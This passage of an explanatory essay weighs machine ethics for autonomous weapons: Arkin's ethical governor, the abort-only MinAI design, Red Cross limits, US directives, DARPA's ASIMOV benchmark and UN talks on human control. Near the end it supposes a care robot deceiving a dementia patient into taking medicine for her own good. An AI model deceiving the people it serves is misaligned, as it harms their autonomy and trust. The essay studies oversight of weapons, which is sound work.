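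In UNODA's 2017 collection, Arkin describes a medical use of the idea, a small humanoid robot with a similar governor that steps in when relations between a patient with early Parkinson's disease and a caregiver start to go wrong. At the time, he thought ethical autonomy was probably a decade or two away from the battlefield. In November 2026, The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* quoted *The Economist* as reporting that experts think engineers could encode the Geneva Conventions in AI weapons, but that such proposals are "not on the table".

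### How much of the advantage comes from ethics?

Arkin compares robots with soldiers, which is the right comparison for an army choosing between them. But like the comparison of Waymo's taxis with human drivers, it can't show what ethical reasoning contributes. A test of that should compare a weapon that uses the governor with the same machine restricted only by a permitted area, a time limit, a list of permitted targets and a map of places it must never hit.

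| Advantage that Arkin claims | Where it comes from | Would the restricted weapon share it? |
|---|---|---|
| It can take risks to protect civilians | It is expendable | Yes |
| It doesn't act from fear or anger | It has no emotions | Yes |
| It doesn't distort evidence to fit its expectations | Well-designed software | Yes, if either weapon achieves it |
| It perceives more | Better sensors | Yes |
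| It combines information faster | Faster computing | Yes |
| It can report soldiers' misconduct | Cameras and a record | Largely |
| It checks each attack against the laws of war | The governor | In part, through its map and target list |

Nearly everything on the list would remain if engineers replaced the governor with simple restrictions. Fleischman, who opposes autonomous weapons, repeats an example from the writer P. W. Singer. Soldiers who burst into a room have milliseconds to work out who is an enemy, but a robot could enter the same room and shoot only at someone who shot first. The robot's advantage comes from being expendable, and the rule it follows is simple.

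The rule would sometimes be wrong. A frightened father might fire at an armed robot that has just broken down his door, and the robot would kill him. A governor could treat him differently only if the robot knew who he was and why he was shooting. A better restriction for this case might be never to shoot back, since the army can replace the robot.

The governor is more useful in cases like the convoy, where it has to search through many possible attacks. But a restricted drone could carry a map with wide margins around every hospital and apartment building, and drop nothing within those margins. This drone would probably protect civilians at least as well, but would let more convoys escape. So the main benefit of ethical reasoning might be greater military effectiveness for the same level of harm to civilians. That would still count as operational value, but it isn't the humanitarian benefit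 that Arkin emphasises. His demonstrations didn't measure either benefit, because they didn't include a restricted drone for comparison.

Some machine ethicists claim that machines could become better moral reasoners than people, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject as a reason for building moral machines. Arkin's argument doesn't depend on this bolder claim. His governor reasons far more crudely than a military lawyer would, but it applies its rules every time, without the grief or anger that can affect soldiers who have seen friends die.

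This kind of consistency would address most of the misconduct in the survey. A soldier who kicks a civilian has usually lost his temper, and better moral reasoning might not have stopped him. Good reasoning might have helped the troops who had faced situations in which they didn't know what to do, but a program could provide it by advising soldiers and leaving the decision to them.

### Telling who is still fighting

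The most practical objection is that the governor, like the Ethan program for unmanned aircraft, can't make good decisions without accurate information. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has long argued that robots can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

Sparrow explains in *Robots and Respect* why it is so difficult for a robot to identify legitimate targets. It has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while moving and in poor light. Even if it recognises a rifle correctly, the man carrying it may not be a fighter, because men in many parts of the world carry weapons as a matter of honour. A tank may be decommissioned and standing in a playground with children climbing on it. Soldiers who want to surrender could carry a beacon, but a badly wounded man who has lost his unit may have no way to signal, and he can look just like a man lying in ambush.

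Arkin accepts that this problem is unsolved and calls accurate recognition a major assumption of his research. He answers that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait and gather more information. That is an advantage over a soldier, but only if the robot's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. A recognition program can be very confident that an umbrella is a rifle. Caution also makes a robot less useful in combat. In a crowded town, a properly cautious robot might hardly ever fire, and its commanders would be tempted to lower the level of confidence it needs before firing.

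The philosopher Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, replies that the difficulty depends on the job. A robot at a checkpoint needs very good judgement about people. The British Brimstone missile, when it selects its own targets within a set area, only has to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, and a large red cross on a roof is easy to recognise. In October 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard says a drone with Arkin's governor and the hospital's coordinates would not have fired on its own, although a person could have overridden it.

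Howard is probably right about Kunduz, but a list of coordinates is about as simple as a weapon's restrictions can be, and following it takes no ethical reasoning. Galliott and Scholz, two researchers on military ethics, call a weapon that only vetoes strikes on protected things "MinAI". Brimstone supports the same conclusion, since its narrow job makes the recognition problem manageable. Ethical reasoning would be most useful at the checkpoint, where recognition is also hardest.

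The war in Ukraine offers evidence for both sides. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed describes a video that another soldier showed him outside a drone school near Kyiv. In it, a human-piloted drone strikes several men as they load a casualty into a vehicle marked with a red cross. When Reed discussed such attacks with the students, some treated uncertainty about who was a medic as permission to fire.

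This is one soldier's account, but it fits Arkin's first premise closely. A governor with a working camera would have recognised the red cross and blocked the attack. Reed also shows why the camera might not be enough. Medics wear uniforms and may carry light weapons without losing their legal protection. An ordinary soldier who helps carry a stretcher doesn't gain that protection, though the wounded man on it is still protected. It's hard to see how a robot with a drone's narrow view could tell these people apart, and human pilots struggle to do it too.

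Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, made a similar point to WGCU in November 2026. She worries that current technology can't interpret the signals that distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. She sees this as a reason to doubt that autonomous weapons can obey the Geneva Conventions at all.

### Can anyone write the judgement down?

Even perfect recognition would not satisfy critics such as the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argued in 2015 that moral judgement can't take the form of rules. On their view, people judge well by perceiving what matters in a situation, imagining alternatives and revising their principles when a case makes those principles look wrong. They hold that no list of rules could capture this, so no machine that runs on such a list could replace human judgement.

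Sparrow agrees that the governor relies on an impoverished account of ethics, and his best example is proportionality. How many civilian deaths an attack can justify depends on what the attack would achieve, whether another weapon or plan would achieve the same thing, and whether the chance will come again. An officer needs to understand the whole battle to answer these questions, but the convoy demonstration reduced them to a number from 1 to 5.

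Arkin replies that war is unusually well suited to rules, because states have already written many of them down and broadly agree on them. This works well for prohibitions, such as the one on attacking hospitals, but badly for proportionality, where the law sets a standard and leaves the commander to apply it. Under the governor, people settle the target's importance beforehand, so the judgement is human but can go out of date. If refugees join a targeted convoy an hour later, the governor may count them as extra casualties, but it won't reassess whether the convoy is still worth attacking.

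Fleischman goes further and calls the project impossible. He draws on an argument that a complete formal system of moral reasoning would need a description of every relevant fact. But soldiers don't have such a description either, and Arkin only has to show that robots would behave better than soldiers.

Howard would give up on complete rules. He and a colleague want machines to learn moral habits from examples, somewhat as children do, and to add these habits to a core of fixed law. Arkin objects that nobody could then predict the robot's behaviour or get a proper justification from it. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they often invent their justifications afterwards. That may be true of people, but armies manage unpredictable soldiers by training them one at a time, whereas a fleet of 1,000 drones could all learn the same bad habit at once.

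The objection about rules looks dated now that large language models can handle unfamiliar situations without a rule for each one, but this ability doesn't make them fit to choose targets. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Pentagon in 2026 that its Claude models were not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. The best current reason for not letting such models decide when to fire may be how often they fail, which engineers can measure, rather than a principled limit on what machines can do.

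### The right reasons and respect

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even if a machine always chose correctly, its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, because a machine can't act for the right reasons. They compare the machine to a soldier who hates the enemy's ethnic group and enlists to kill its members, but who shoots only at lawful targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him to war.

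Part of what disturbs us about the hateful soldier is what he might do when nobody is watching, but a robot has no hidden wish to kill civilians. Like Sison and Redín's distinction between making and acting, the rest of the objection doesn't show that the robot would do its job badly. If a family survives because a drone held its fire, the drone's lack of a good motive doesn't leave them worse off.

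Sparrow's main objection is that autonomous weapons fail to respect the people they target. Like the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person should express an attitude to him as a person. A soldier who fires at an enemy at least acknowledges what makes that enemy a legitimate target. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon fires, in a fundamental sense nobody has decided whether its victim should live or die.

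Jenkins and Purves rejected this in a reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. A gunner who shells a hillside several miles away doesn't decide about any particular person on it, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but would kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect.

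The reply is strong, particularly from the civilians' point of view. Sparrow himself had granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted domains, is better than critics usually admit. He still thinks the concern about respect is enough to support a ban, and he has returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, an essay on whole military operations, which he treats as the next step after autonomous weapons. But he doesn't object equally to every machine that selects a target. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he said it was hard to get too worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

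Both objections apply with or without the governor, because the restricted weapon also lacks good motives and kills people whom nobody has individually chosen. Anyone convinced by them should oppose both weapons or insist that a person approve every strike, and the governor would make no difference to either position.

### Is the governor a smoke-screen?

Some critics call the project an ethical smoke-screen that makes autonomous weapons look acceptable while companies and armies build them. Fleischman suspects it is a "salve to the consciences" of researchers who take military money, and he thinks computer scientists should condemn it.

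This is unfair as a charge about Arkin's motives. He asked for a moratorium and accepted the possibility of a ban, which someone trying to hurry the weapons into use would be unlikely to do. His small grant and the silence that followed suggest that the military didn't find the governor very useful, even as publicity.

Weapons that select their own targets are already in use without ethical reasoning. Ukrainian quadcopters were killing Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The same article describes a Russian drone that exploded in the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Its operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, and its software, which could recognise propane tanks, was supposed to choose the exact point to hit. It struck an apartment building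 on the way and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

A governor would have had few choices to evaluate, so the deaths don't prove that weapons need ethics. Sparrow told Jacobin that the drone was not making "an enormous amount of choice", because people had already picked the station and the kind of object to hit. The drone then failed to fly around a building, which is a navigation fault. A governor might have blocked the attack if its constraints protected civilian petrol stations, but the people who chose the target would also have chosen those constraints.

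The smoke-screen charge is more convincing as a warning about how other people use Arkin's argument. Sankaet Pathak, whose company Foundation makes armed humanoid robots and says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract, told Duncan that such robots will eventually help to protect people. At UN talks in 2026, an American official argued against an international standard that might delay autonomous weapons, saying that human judgement and control in armed conflict "are often flawed". That is close to Arkin's first premise, but Arkin concluded from it that armies should keep these weapons out of war until a humanitarian benefit had been demonstrated.

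## Are narrow prohibitions and human control enough for autonomous weapons?

Armies might be able to prevent some of the worst mistakes in war with much less software than Arkin's ethical governor needs. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a weapon that people aim in the usual way and that can make only one decision by itself, which is to abort. They call this approach MinAI, for "minimally-just" AI. It works like this:

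1. People choose a target through the military's normal procedures and give it to the weapon.
2. As the weapon approaches, its sensors examine the area it is about to hit.
3. If it detects something protected that the planners didn't expect, it abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction, which might be to fly into empty ground.
4. It logs the decision so that people can review it.

The protected people and objects include red crosses, wounded soldiers and people who are surrendering. Engineers could also program in the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites.

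MaxAI, at the other extreme, is a "maximally-just" weapon that would reason about everything permitted or required. Galliott and Scholz consider Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at one.

A MinAI weapon is an implicit ethical agent because it doesn't have to represent why a hospital matters. If it protected civilians as well as a weapon with a governor does, van Wynsberghe and Robbins would be right about the machines whose mistakes do the most harm.

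### Why less might be better

Galliott and Scholz prefer MinAI mainly because it has less to interpret. A MaxAI weapon has to apply values to many kinds of input and settle conflicts between people's interests, and it could make a fatal mistake at any point. A MinAI weapon mostly has to recognise things, and if it fails to recognise a hospital, it only does what an ordinary bomb would have done.

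They also think MinAI stays closer to human decisions, because a person chose the target and other people listed what the weapon must avoid. They worry that officers who leave hard decisions to a more sophisticated system will get worse at making them and won't be able to take over if it fails.

Their remaining reason is that engineers could build MinAI with existing technology. In 2018 they doubted that a small, disposable weapon could ever carry enough computing power for anything like general intelligence. They concluded that armies have a moral duty to develop MinAI, while MaxAI is at best optional and might even be unethical.

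The first reason is the strongest, since a module that can only abort can't start an attack that nobody ordered. But if soldiers have called for a strike because a tank is firing at them, a false alarm that aborts the strike could get them killed.

### Eight strikes prevented, twenty lost

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an army orders 1,000 strikes, 10 of which would hit a protected object the planners didn't expect. The weapon's detector catches 80% of these 10 and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other 990.

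| What is at the target | Strikes | Weapon aborts | Weapon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected protected object | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| No unexpected protected object | 990 | About 20 | About 970 |

The detector prevents eight of the ten mistakes but also aborts about 20 strikes that should have gone ahead. Only 8 of its 28 aborts (about 29%) are correct, so commanders might come to see it as a nuisance even though it protects hospitals.

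Losing 20 strikes matters little if a person can review the images and order the attack again an hour later, but much more if the target is a rocket launcher that will have fired by then. The tradeoff also depends on how common mistakes are. If only one strike in 1,000 would hit something protected, the same detector would prevent 0.8 mistakes on average and still lose about 20 strikes.

Planners can prevent some of these mistakes more simply by checking each target against a list of known hospitals and schools before launch. The detector helps most when the planners' information is wrong or when the situation changes after the check, for example because an ambulance arrives.

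In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 100 people. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reports that the United States mistook the school for a military target and used an AI targeting system in planning the strike. The United States hasn't released the findings of its investigation.

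A MinAI weapon would have spared the school if it had carried an accurate map of Iranian schools. But if it had carried a copy of the planners' map, and that map was wrong, it would probably have repeated their mistake. A camera might not have helped, because schools don't usually have a protective symbol on the roof. So the weapon's list of protected sites should come from a different source than the target list, which is a matter of good record-keeping.

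### Painted crosses

Fighters could defeat MinAI by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that the laws of war already forbid this as perfidy, though they accept that some fighters will do it anyway. They add that a false cross may attract attention, because armies could survey wide areas for the symbol and ask the Red Cross which sites are real.

They also limit the veto to *unexpected* objects, so the weapon doesn't abort when it detects a cross that planners have already established is false. In the invented example, suppose the enemy paints crosses on 100 of the 990 lawful targets. With the same detection rate, the weapon would abort 80 of those strikes and about 18 of the rest, so the army would lose about 98 strikes instead of 20. If planners mark the crosses as known fakes, the army regains most of the 80.

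The same limit means that MinAI can't restrain a commander who wants to hit a hospital, because he only has to record the hospital as expected. MinAI guards against error much better than against malice, though its log might help a later investigation.

The enemy could also shoot at the weapon's sensor. Galliott and Scholz answer that if the target does this in self-defence, it isn't behaving like a humanitarian site, so the weapon doesn't need its veto. This seems to overlook that soldiers in the next street might shoot at a drone heading for a clinic.

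A subtler trick is to paint a pattern that fools the software but that people don't notice. In one experiment, researchers added marks that looked like ordinary wear to stop signs, and a program classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. An enemy might use such marks to hide a real red cross from a weapon. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team, which found that standard detectors still recognised the altered signs every time. The first team had tested a classifier on cropped pictures, but a weapon has to find the sign in a whole scene.

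This is reassuring about those particular signs, but it doesn't rule out a better pattern, and Galliott and Scholz call for more research. They want governments to publish the MinAI code and images so that anyone can test them and poorer countries can use them. Publication would help attackers too, but people who secure software often accept that risk because secret flaws tend to last longer.

### What a list of protected things leaves out

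A MinAI weapon would probably have ignored the taxi beside the convoy in Arkin's demonstration, because the taxi had no red cross and its driver wasn't surrendering. The weapon never assesses proportionality. It can't determine whether the target is military, whether a smaller bomb would be enough, or whether waiting an hour would let the civilians leave.

One of Galliott and Scholz's own examples has this problem. They suggest that AI could prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. Engineers could build a train detector, but aborting the strike might be the wrong choice if destroying the bridge would stop an army from reaching a city that night. A rule that always spares the train is a crude way to judge proportionality in advance, because it ignores what destroying the bridge would achieve.

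Galliott and Scholz deliberately leave these judgements to people. MinAI is only meant to catch some of the mistakes that get through the normal targeting process. Its success therefore depends on how good that process is, and AI is now becoming part of it. The American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. But in November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that developing targets still relies less on AI than on human-led investigation.

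People could check targets even at that pace. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which seven officers working in parallel could finish in about a day. Ten minutes may well be too little to find out that a building has become a school, but an army could assign 70 officers and give them 100 minutes per target. A shortage of time is therefore a weak excuse for leaving such targets unchecked, though it is a better one when a missile is about to hit a ship.

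### Limits on time, place and target

The International Committee of the Red Cross would restrain these weapons mostly from the outside. In 2021 it recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It proposed four kinds of limit for the rest:

- Targets: only things that are military by nature, such as tanks.
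- Duration, area and scale: narrow enough for a person to exercise judgement about the specific attack.
- Situations: only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

This is envelopment for weapons, and it requires no moral content in the machine. A clock is enough to enforce a time limit. Suppose civilian vehicles pass through a patch of forest at random, once every two hours on average. If a drone hunts there for ten minutes, the chance that at least one vehicle passes through is about 8%. If it hunts for six hours, the chance is about 95%. The shorter limit greatly reduces the number of difficult decisions the drone faces without making it any better at them.

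*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* explains why such limits can matter more than the quality of the machine. Anti-radiation missiles typically home in on the strongest radio source in front of them and generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. The paper still treats them as reliable because they behave predictably. If one hits a civilian transmitter, the fault lies with whoever fired it into an area that had both.

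The same article argues that an army could permissibly let an autonomous weapon clear an enemy trench without supervision, if the army confined it to the trench and to a short period. Artillery crews already shell trenches without making a fresh judgement about each shell. The comparison is fair to the weapon's users, but soldiers also surrender in trenches, and a drone with a camera might be able to detect raised hands, which a shell can't. If it can, the better design combines the narrow limits with a MinAI veto.

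Duane Davis, Donald Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School write limits like these into the mission itself. In their method, developed for naval robots, people define a mission as a series of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or the violation of a constraint, and the mission specifies what the robot does next in each case. For example, a robot boat looking for a missing sailor might move to a second area if the first is empty, and return to base if it can't continue without leaving its permitted zone. Before launch, software checks that the mission is properly formed and that the particular robot can carry it out. A human crew could follow the same orders, so a commander can assess them much as she would assess orders for people.

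This method is an attractive way to keep people in charge of a robot that works alone for hours. However, a rule like "stop if civilians are nearby" is hard to enforce, unlike "stay inside this zone", because the robot has to recognise civilians. The method also covers only the outcomes that people wrote down. It would probably work very well for a minesweeper and much less well for a drone in a crowded town.

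### When jamming cuts the link

Supervision is the easiest limit for an enemy to remove. Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves drones that a pilot steers by radio, and both armies jam the signal. A common answer is to let software finish the attack. The pilot locks the drone onto a target, and the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. A person still chooses what to hit in these attacks, but some weapons select targets without a person, as Ukraine's autonomous quadcopters appear to have done. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't reveal how much people took part in a given attack.

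When the link goes dead, a drone can do one of three things:

- It can give up, by returning or landing. Control is preserved, but the enemy can now defeat a whole fleet with a jammer.
- It can finish attacking the target its pilot chose. The pilot made the decision but can no longer change it.
- It can look for a new target, which means that no person has chosen what it hits.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed jamming among the causes of failure that could lead a weapon to hit unintended targets, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The directive also required designers of unmanned semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that a weapon would not select new targets by itself if it lost contact.

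MinAI could be most useful when a drone is finishing an attack. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time a soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands, or someone can carry a stretcher into view. A pilot could turn the drone away if the link still worked, but if it had failed, only the drone's own software could stop the attack. The software would need to recognise surrender, which is difficult, but it wouldn't need to reason.

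Jamming gives armies a reason to use autonomous weapons, but it doesn't force them to. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, sometimes more than ten kilometres long. Radio jamming doesn't affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Fibres can snag or break, and they limit where a drone can go, so they won't suit every mission. Still, an army that says it had to let its weapons choose targets should explain why fibre-controlled drones would not have worked.

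### What American policy requires

American forces operate under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in 2023. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input before continuing.

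Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the main exceptions. They include supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles by firing at objects, such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use non-lethal force against objects. These exceptions follow much the same logic as the Red Cross's limits, because shooting at an incoming missile does not involve mistaking a civilian for a target, and there may be no time to ask a person for approval.

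The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observes. It could describe very different amounts of control, from an officer who approves every strike to one who releases 50 drones over a forest after carefully studying the map.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter against a rushed revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide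 to the policy.

Other documents suggest that policy may be moving toward less human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, according to an NDTV article based on a Bloomberg report. A human currently starts each action, but the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. That response could be consistent with the doctrine, since the relevant chapter is about the future.

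The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee evidently considers control and wide use compatible.

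Written rules don't ensure that people monitor autonomous systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and those on four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But human control of these systems includes continuous monitoring, so it is worrying that some of the people building them didn't know whether it would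 happen.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

Nobody has put a weapon with an ethical governor, a MinAI weapon and a weapon with only a clock and a map through the same test. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding a programme called ASIMOV that could make such a test possible. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it, but it doesn't build weapons or write software for them. DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales.

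The call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out the method:

1. The contractors break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI into things they can measure. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
2. They build a simulator that generates military scenarios, such as an aircraft looking for a target on the ground, as cameras, lasers and radar would detect them.
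3. They vary the scenarios and rate how ethically difficult each one is.
4. They run existing control programs through the scenarios and score how well each performs.

DARPA hopes people will eventually use such scores to assign "autonomy readiness levels", much as engineers already grade the maturity of new technologies. The agency compares the idea to an electrical code, from which an electrician picks the parts that apply to a shed or a factory.

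DARPA also set two standards for the benchmarks themselves, coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of scenarios and control programs that a benchmark can evaluate. Repeatability is how much the score changes when the scenario changes slightly. In the second phase, contractors must make the benchmark as compact as possible while keeping 90% of its earlier coverage.

Repeatability is harder to judge in ethics than in engineering. If the score for an attack drops sharply when a civilian moves one metre, the benchmark may be unstable, or the move may have put her inside the blast radius, in which case the score should drop. The contractors will need an independent way to tell these cases apart, and experts may disagree about the hardest scenarios.

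Two features of the design limit what the scores could show. First, several of DARPA's examples of ethical behaviour concern the developers, such as whether they took steps to minimise bias or documented their methods, so a weapon without any ethical reasoning could score well on them. Second, DARPA wants to measure how weapons reason about an engagement, rather than how well they detect and classify objects. Separating the two makes the research cleaner, but a weapon with an excellent score could still kill a civilian because its software mistook him for a soldier.

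Even so, the simulator could be very valuable for comparing these approaches. Researchers could run the same 1,000 scenarios once with the governor, once with a MinAI veto and once with simple limits on time and area, then count civilian deaths and lost targets for each. They could add recognition errors at realistic rates. The programme's call doesn't specifically include this comparison, but the programme's tools seem well suited to it.

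The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, has said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA announced the contracts in December 2024 and planned two phases over 24 months, with the second as an option. On that timetable, the work would finish around the end of 2026. *ASIMOV*, DARPA's summary of the programme, includes no results, so it can't yet support either side of the argument about machine ethics.

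### Promises of human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A draft from September 2026 would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. American and Russian negotiators got that requirement removed, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably" and a provision on ethical considerations, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report.

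Losing the verification requirement is the most serious of these for anyone who favours MinAI. Galliott and Scholz rely on people to choose lawful targets and on the weapon only to catch exceptions. If AI selects the target and nobody checks its choice, a weapon that detects only red crosses and raised hands will attack almost anything else.

The treaty's members met in Geneva for a review conference from November 16 to 20. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. Ukraine supported a protocol or was open to one, even though its own army depends heavily on drones, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*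 (2026).

Under a compromise that delegates reached early on November 21, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people. The laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them.

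Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt (2022), in *Taming the Killer Robot*, argue that a general ban on autonomous weapons would be nearly impossible to define or enforce, because such a weapon may differ from a civilian drone by only a few lines of software. A ban might also drive development into secret programmes run by people who care less about safety. They want international standards for design and use instead. Their point about enforcement is a good one, but it also counts against many of their own standards. An inspector who can't tell whether a drone is autonomous can't easily tell whether an officer verified its target either. Limits on physical features, such as battery life or warhead size, would be easier to check.

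The United States and China made their own statements the same week. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

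Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He first referred to *any* military decision that AI makes, then said that AI should not be autonomous for *major* military actions, and later that no major operation should be launched without a person involved. The first version might require a person to approve each strike. Under the last, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Xinhua's wording is even broader and could fit almost any arrangement in which someone can switch the system off.

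The two countries had made a more precise commitment in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House and the Chinese government both included this in their official summaries. That promise is far easier to keep than a similar one about drones, because a nuclear launch is a rare decision that a handful of people can make, whereas a drone war involves thousands of decisions a week, many of them where radios don't work.

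## Does ethical reasoning make robots easier to trust and people easier to hold responsible?

Governments want human control of weapons partly so that someone can be held responsible for what the weapons do. Soldiers have to trust a weapon before they will use it. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds that armed forces developing such systems need the trust of the public and of allies.

Trust and responsibility also affect how useful a care robot is. Suppose the medicine robot decides 40 times a day whether to call a nurse. If the nurses don't trust it and spend five minutes checking each decision, they lose more than three hours a day, and the care home might do better without the robot. The home may not buy it if nobody will say who pays when a resident comes to harm. So ethical reasoning could have operational value even if it led to the same decisions as fixed rules, as long as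 it made the robot easier to trust or made it easier to hold people responsible for the robot's mistakes.

### Two kinds of trust

*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of trust. The first is confidence that something will behave predictably, as when a driver trusts her car to start in the morning. The second is interpersonal trust, which depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough in war to earn the first kind, so soldiers will need the second. But armies currently buy, train with and deploy weapons in ways that give soldiers no chance to develop it.

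Formosa and Ryan point out that ethical constraints could make the first kind of trust harder to earn. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, but a bomb with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child, so the soldiers who called for the strike can't be sure what it will do. Ethics might also make a care robot less trustworthy if it deceives a patient with dementia into taking her medicine for her own good. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust doesn't count for or against artificial moral agents in general.

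Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent for machine ethicists to argue both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make people trust them. They doubt that "trust" is the right word, since people feel betrayed when a friend lets them down but only disappointed when a machine does. They also ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. They would open the algorithm to scrutiny, give designers a code of conduct and certify the process, much as Fairtrade certifies coffee. Manufacturers could do all of this for a robot that follows fixed rules.

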